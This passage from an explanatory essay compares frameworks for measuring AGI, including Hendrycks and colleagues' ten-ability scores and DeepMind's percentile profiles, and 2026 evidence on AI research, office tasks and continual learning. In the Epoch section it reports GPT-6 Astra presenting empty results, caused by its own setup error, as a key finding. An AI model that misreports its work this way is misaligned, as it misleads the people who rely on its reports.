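| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that fits fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
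| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after it has been rotated | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Write down what a speaker says | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
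| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The profile is very uneven. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics, yet it couldn't store anything new for later. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, since the model has to learn the context again in every interaction. They consider it perhaps the most important obstacle to AGI. (Memory that lasts is a research problem in its own right.)

Retrieval is uneven too. GPT-5 could produce ideas and words quickly, but it got none of the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false statements. One example question in the test is about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, and a good answer points out that there was no such campaign. A similar gap remained in April 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy yet on the company's knowledge test but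 did worse on hallucination than the best models.

Flexibility counts for very little in the total score. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, listed under on-the-spot reasoning, is worth one point out of 100. A completely rigid system could therefore score 99%, provided its rigidity did not lower its score on the other tasks.

GPT-5 scored 0 on that item, although Haznitrama and colleagues found that it sorted cards about as well as people. The results may differ because Hendrycks and colleagues used GPT-5's automatic mode, in which the system sets how much it reasons, while Haznitrama and colleagues turned reasoning on. In earlier experiments, models that sorted cards well after reasoning could fail completely when they had to answer immediately.

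The definition describes tasks and gives examples but has no fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time, which makes it harder for companies to train for the test. But two graders can give the same model different total scores.

### Scores for newer models

No total score for a 2026 model seems to have been published. In August 2026, the definition's web page, *A Definition of AGI*, still gave the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 as its examples.

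The total would probably have risen since then, but by less than progress on individual tests might suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues place the ARC-AGI puzzles under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 was only 3 points short of the maximum. A model that got full marks there and otherwise matched GPT-5 would score 60%. GPT-5 already had all 10 points in mathematics, so later advances there can't raise the total. The definition requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult, so a system earns no extra points for going far beyond them.

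A numerical definition has not settled arguments about whether AGI exists. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* recounts an exchange in September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and well-known critic of AI companies, replied that Huang had offered no evidence or definition. Marcus is a co-author of the ten-ability definition, but Forrester complains that he judged the claim by a different list of requirements, several of which it considers closer to superintelligence.

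### How much a missing ability should cost

Because the abilities are weighted equally, a system that completely lacks one ability loses 10 points. If GPT-5 had gained a perfect long-term memory and nothing else, its total would have risen from 57% to 67%. A system that could not store any new memories but was perfect at everything else would score 90%.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that under equal weights, a system can earn 9 points for speed even if it cannot retain new information from one session to the next. He objects that such a system hardly deserves to be called generally intelligent. This seems fair, because an assistant that handles a legal case for three months needs to remember what happened in the first week, and answering faster won't make up for forgetting it.

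Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept the point. They chose equal weights to encourage breadth, but say other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a total can hide a critical failure, using the same example of a system that scores 90% overall with no memory storage. They advise reporting the whole profile along with the total.

The choice of abilities matters as much as the weights. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes another generality score based on the same human theory. Its cognitive part covers quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning, and it assesses memory and speed separately. GPT-5's total changes a great deal with such decisions, even though its abilities stay the same:

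| Way of calculating the total | GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Ten abilities with equal weights | 57% |
| Memory storage counts for 30%, and the other nine share the rest | 44% |
| Speed left out | 60% |
| Only mathematics, reasoning, vision, and reading and writing | 78% |

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) changes the type of average instead. An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness. A geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes a root, so one very low score pulls the whole result down. For ten abilities scored from 0 to 100, the formula is

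geometric mean = (score 1 × score 2 × … × score 10)^(1/10)

Suppose a system scores 100 on nine abilities and 10 on a tenth. Its ordinary average is 91 and its geometric mean is about 79. If it scores 0 on the tenth instead, the ordinary average is 90, but the geometric mean is 0.

This reflects the importance of a missing ability, but it overcorrects, because a model that scored zero on just one ability would get the same overall score as a model that could do nothing. To avoid this, a tester can replace zeros with a small number, but the result then depends heavily on the number chosen. GPT-5's scores on the four parts of working memory were 100, 0, 25 and 50. The paper gives a geometric mean of 1.9, which implies that it replaced the 0 with about 0.0001. Replacing it with 1 would have given 18.8.

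No formula can suit every purpose, because different jobs need different abilities. The missing memory matters to the lawyer with the three-month case but not to someone who wants a letter translated.

### DeepMind's comparison with a sample of people

In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a framework that does without a single total. It also has ten faculties, but they come from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science more broadly:

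- Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions.
- Two combine the others: problem solving and social cognition.

Cognitive flexibility is one of six executive functions, next to planning and inhibitory control.

Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, preferably secret ones that an independent party has checked. They then give the same tasks to a large, representative sample of adults. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. For example, a model might outperform 95% of people at reasoning but only 20% at learning.

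Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on even one faculty has significant cognitive weaknesses. Most people would not meet this standard. If people's scores on the ten faculties are normally distributed and all correlate with each other at 0.5, about the usual figure for mental tests, only one person in eleven is above the median on all ten. Scoring at the 45th percentile for attention is an ordinary human weakness, but hardly any healthy person remembers nothing from yesterday. How far a system falls below the median therefore deserves more attention than whether it falls below it at all.

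The framework has not yet produced a profile of a real system. The paper shows only hypothetical profiles because several faculties lack good tests. To fill these gaps, DeepMind ran a contest, announced by Burnell and colleagues, with $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes how zxsimon and a partner won a prize for a test of executive functions. The contest has produced some new tests, but a full profile would also need the large human sample.

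### Whether human abilities suit machines

Both frameworks borrow their categories from research on people, and machines' abilities may not group in the same way. Psychologists identified the Cattell-Horn-Carroll abilities by finding which test scores correlate in people. Ilić and Gignac expected their 12 tests to form four of the same groups in language models, beneath the general factor, but that arrangement didn't fit the data. They found only one smaller group, which combined knowledge with reading.

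This is some evidence against applying the human map of abilities to machines, but it isn't very strong. The tests didn't measure all four abilities well, and knowledge and reading are closely related in people too.

Hendrycks and colleagues defend the human list by arguing that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues are more cautious. They think some human abilities probably won't matter for machines, and machines will probably have abilities people lack. For instance, current systems can already generate images directly and take in text without seeing or hearing it. Burnell and colleagues therefore present their list as a starting point, and they judge what a system achieves without requiring it to work like a brain.

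Processing speed, for example, is a fairly stable trait in people, but in a machine it depends partly on the computer and the network connection. The same model could therefore score higher on faster hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues still count speed as a tenth of general intelligence, while Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring it separately from the ten faculties.

The two groups also disagree about tools. Suppose an assistant saves a client's address in a file and looks it up a week later. Burnell and colleagues, who prefer to test the whole system, would ask how well it keeps track of information over time. By that standard, the assistant remembered the address. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long inputs and external searches as workarounds that hide the lack of a real memory. They argue that looking up facts in a database is no substitute for learning from experience.

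Krakauer takes the opposite view and compares testing a model without its tools to forbidding a literate person to write anything down. For someone choosing an assistant, it makes little difference where the address was stored. But Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind the kind of learning that makes an assistant better at its job after a year of practice, which a file of addresses doesn't provide. Burnell and colleagues point out that if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches. They suggest deciding case by case which tools to allow.

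Neither framework yet includes evidence of how well its profiles predict performance at real work. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system that can't plan will struggle with long tasks, and that one with poor social understanding will handle people badly. Both predictions are plausible, but Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that they still have to be tested.

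## Open-ended work and learning that lasts

In most of the tests so far, the designer knows the right answer or the way to win, and the test is over within hours. Much human work is more open-ended and lasts longer. A scientist may spend years on a question without knowing whether it has an answer, and a firm expects an employee to be better at her job in the second year than in the first. The 2026 evidence on how AI handles such work is mixed. AI has solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, but the best models have failed ordinary office tasks at a research group.

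### Problems that nobody had solved

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's Claude models. The conjecture, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, dates from 1859 and was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in the six months before December, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four.

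OpenAI released the largest batch on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that its model attempted about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372. It fully solved 63% of those 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, at a cost the paper very roughly estimates at $100 to $1,000.

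The model can't have memorised these solutions, because nobody had written them. A computer can sometimes disprove a general statement by trying many candidates until it finds a counterexample, but that doesn't explain most of OpenAI's results, because only 21% were counterexamples. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

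It is less clear that these count as unfamiliar tasks. The solutions were new, but the models had been trained on an enormous amount of mathematics. The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised his own work in the results. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes a favourite trick of his, which replaces a manifold (a kind of curved space) with an object from a different branch of mathematics. The trick and two papers that use it appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, in his view, could hardly be less alike.

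So the model relied on published ideas, but it also did something people find difficult. Without a hint, most of Gick and Holyoak's students didn't apply the fortress story to the tumour. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't rule out hints in the rest. But it is hard to see who would have known to give the hint needed here. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) goes further, crediting all 372 papers with "clever new ideas", but he wrote this three days after the release, when few people can have read many of them.

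The results are therefore very good evidence that AI can find new combinations of known methods, even distantly related ones. They are weaker evidence of efficient learning in Chollet's sense, because the models already had so much relevant knowledge. Mathematical problems also have exact goals, and a proof is either valid or not.

### Choosing which experiment to run

Most research requires experiments, and a researcher who chooses them badly wastes time and money. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI models choose experiments in eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model being tested describes an experiment in words but never writes code. A separate coding agent carries out the experiment and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. The model can use up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor.

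Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coding agent and the same limits. They compared each model with the best human attempt:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score ÷ computing time the model needs to reach it

If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of 20 models, at 2.3, but because there were only eight tasks, the true figure could plausibly be from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4 had 0.03. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including salary.

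The run records also contain some evidence about flexibility. Older models such as o1 tended to take their first workable solution and only adjust its settings, much as Luchins's subjects kept using the long jar routine. Newer models are more likely to keep finding improvements. GPT-5 improved on its chosen solution after the thirtieth hour in 21% of its runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 43%. But the best human researchers were better at judging results. They first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

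None of the 540 final solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a major component new to the literature. The experts didn't invent any such component either, so this result doesn't set models apart from people. Of the experts' solutions, 72% combined published components, 20% followed a known recipe and 8% changed a component substantially.

The tasks were easier than much real research in that the models didn't have to decide which problem was worth working on and could quickly get a reliable score for each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts Opus was compared with had seen their scores.

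### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), each task has a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet, and a model's score is the percentage it meets. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

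In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a new round in November with six models, again graded by hand. Fable 5.2 reached 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the benchmarks evidently don't measure something that matters in this work.

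In one of the October failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but limited their answers to too little text, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these empty results as a key finding about what the models could do. In another task, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

In the November round, Hong found that the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Relying on a first attempt resembles the Einstellung effect in chess players, and a model that overrates its draft is even less likely to revise it. But a model may also stop early because its training rewarded it for delivering a finished answer. A tester could check this by asking for several quite different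 versions and having a person choose among them.

No model passed a single task, which is good evidence that Epoch can't yet leave this work to AI unsupervised. It is poor evidence that the models lack an ability that ordinary people have, because the tasks are judged by a specialist organisation's standard and most adults would presumably fail them too. On one task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models did as well as a contractor. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably at the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch drops tasks once models can do them, the test will always consist of tasks that models fail.

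Hong and colleagues note that the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that require judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. This difference probably explains how AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis and still make a bad chart. A computer can check a proof, so it is easy to reward a model for correct proofs in training, but only a person with some taste can tell whether a chart is too crowded.

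### Why new training can erase old skills

A new designer at Epoch might also make a crowded chart in her first week. Her colleagues would correct her, and by the third month she would know the house style. Correcting a deployed model doesn't normally change its weights, so whatever it learns has to stay in its context (the text it is currently processing) or in notes that the harness saves for later. This is why GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, and why ARC Prize measured such different scores for GPT-6 Astra with different harnesses.

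One alternative is to keep training the model on its new experience. But training on a new task can destroy what a network learned on an old one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in 1989.

A very small network is enough to show how it happens. Suppose a café's network predicts the price of an order by adding one weight for each item, and both weights start at zero. Its first task is breakfast orders, which always consist of a coffee and an omelette and cost $12. The two items always appear together, so training raises both weights equally, to 6 each. The second task is afternoon orders, which are just a coffee and cost $3. Training now lowers the coffee weight to 3 and leaves the omelette weight alone, because no afternoon order includes an omelette:

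| Training | Coffee weight | Omelette weight | Predicted breakfast (correct: $12) | Predicted coffee (correct: $3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfasts only | 6 | 6 | $12 | $6 |
| Breakfasts, then coffees | 3 | 6 | $9 | $3 |
| Both mixed together | 3 | 9 | $12 | $3 |

The network no longer predicts the price of breakfast correctly, although the last row shows that it had room for both tasks. Both tasks use the coffee weight, and training on the afternoon orders changed that weight without penalising errors in the breakfast prediction. Large networks have billions of weights, but their tasks also share many of them.

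Mixing old examples into the new training, as in the last row, is called replay. It works, but it requires keeping the old examples and training on them again. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) lists other remedies, including restricting changes to the weights. Another is to freeze the original network and train a small set of additional weights for each new task.

### How much agents learn from experience

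Continual learning means improving with experience while keeping what one already knows. *Continual Learning Exam* tests it with 120 professional tasks, each a series of five related assignments. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next, and later assignments build on what it learned in earlier ones. The models' weights stay fixed, but the agents can keep notes and reusable procedures. The best of 17 systems was Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness. Even though it could revise each failed submission once after feedback, it passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

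These totals are low, but we can't tell from them how much the agent learned. An agent that learned nothing and had a fixed 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would complete about 24% of the tasks and pass about 46% of all the assignments, which is very close to the actual result. But if the later assignments are harder, the agent may have learned a good deal to keep passing them at the same rate.

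Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measure learning more directly by running each system twice, once with its earlier experience and once starting afresh on every problem. In one of their six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure names, and scores higher the fewer searches it makes. An agent that remembers how the database is organised should need fewer and fewer. Halfway through, the tables get new names and formats, so some of what it has learned becomes wrong. The measure is

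gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

If an agent averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15 ÷ 0.60, or 25%. That is about what the best system achieved. The table compares agents that could see their whole history with agents that had to rely on their own notes:

| Model | Gain with the whole history | Gain with its own notes |
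|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping everything works better than special memory systems. This held in most comparisons, though Gemini did slightly better with notes, and a system that extracts memories automatically gave GPT-5.4 a gain of 20.2%. Keeping everything also won't work for a job that lasts years, because a model can only take in a limited amount of text. Most tasks in the test have at most a few dozen problems.

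The agents also tended to form wrong beliefs about the environment early on and keep acting on them after feedback that their answers were wrong. Since many of them could see the whole record, this is better evidence of rigidity than most of the failures in ARC-AGI-3. There also seems to be a trade-off, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 with notes was the best at carrying old knowledge into a changed environment but was worse at taking in new information.

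These models date from the first half of 2026, and stronger ones may learn more. Asawa and colleagues also didn't test systems that update their weights as they work. Experts confirmed that experience should help with each task, but we would need human scores to judge how poor a gain of 25% is.

### Tests of invention

ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is meant to test what Case and Danger call open-ended innovation. This is difficult to score because if the designers already know the best idea, the solver is only rediscovering it, as in earlier versions of ARC-AGI. One way to avoid this is to score how well an idea works without deciding in advance what it should be, as TasteVal does.

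A high score on such a test would be good evidence that a model can invent things in a small artificial world where someone else has set the goal, but not that it can tell which problems are worth solving. A low score in the first months would be a poor predictor of later scores, since the leading score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 99.9% in half a year.

Hassabis has proposed a much harder test, as The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and check whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The early cut-off would keep the theory out of the training data, but testers would still know what a correct answer looks like. Much of what the model would need was already known. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew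 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's law of gravity, but the model would have to connect the two.

A pass would be very strong evidence that a model can produce a deep new theory, provided that neither the training data nor the prompt revealed the answer. A single old book with a modern preface could reveal it, and a prompt asking for a theory in which matter bends space would give the model the central idea.

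A failure would be harder to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1912 than today's models train on, so the model might just be bad at physics. The testers could check this by first giving it problems that physicists had solved by 1911, and then asking it to make smaller discoveries from the next few years. Almost every physicist working in 1911 would have failed the test too, so a failure wouldn't show that the model lacks an ability that people in general have.
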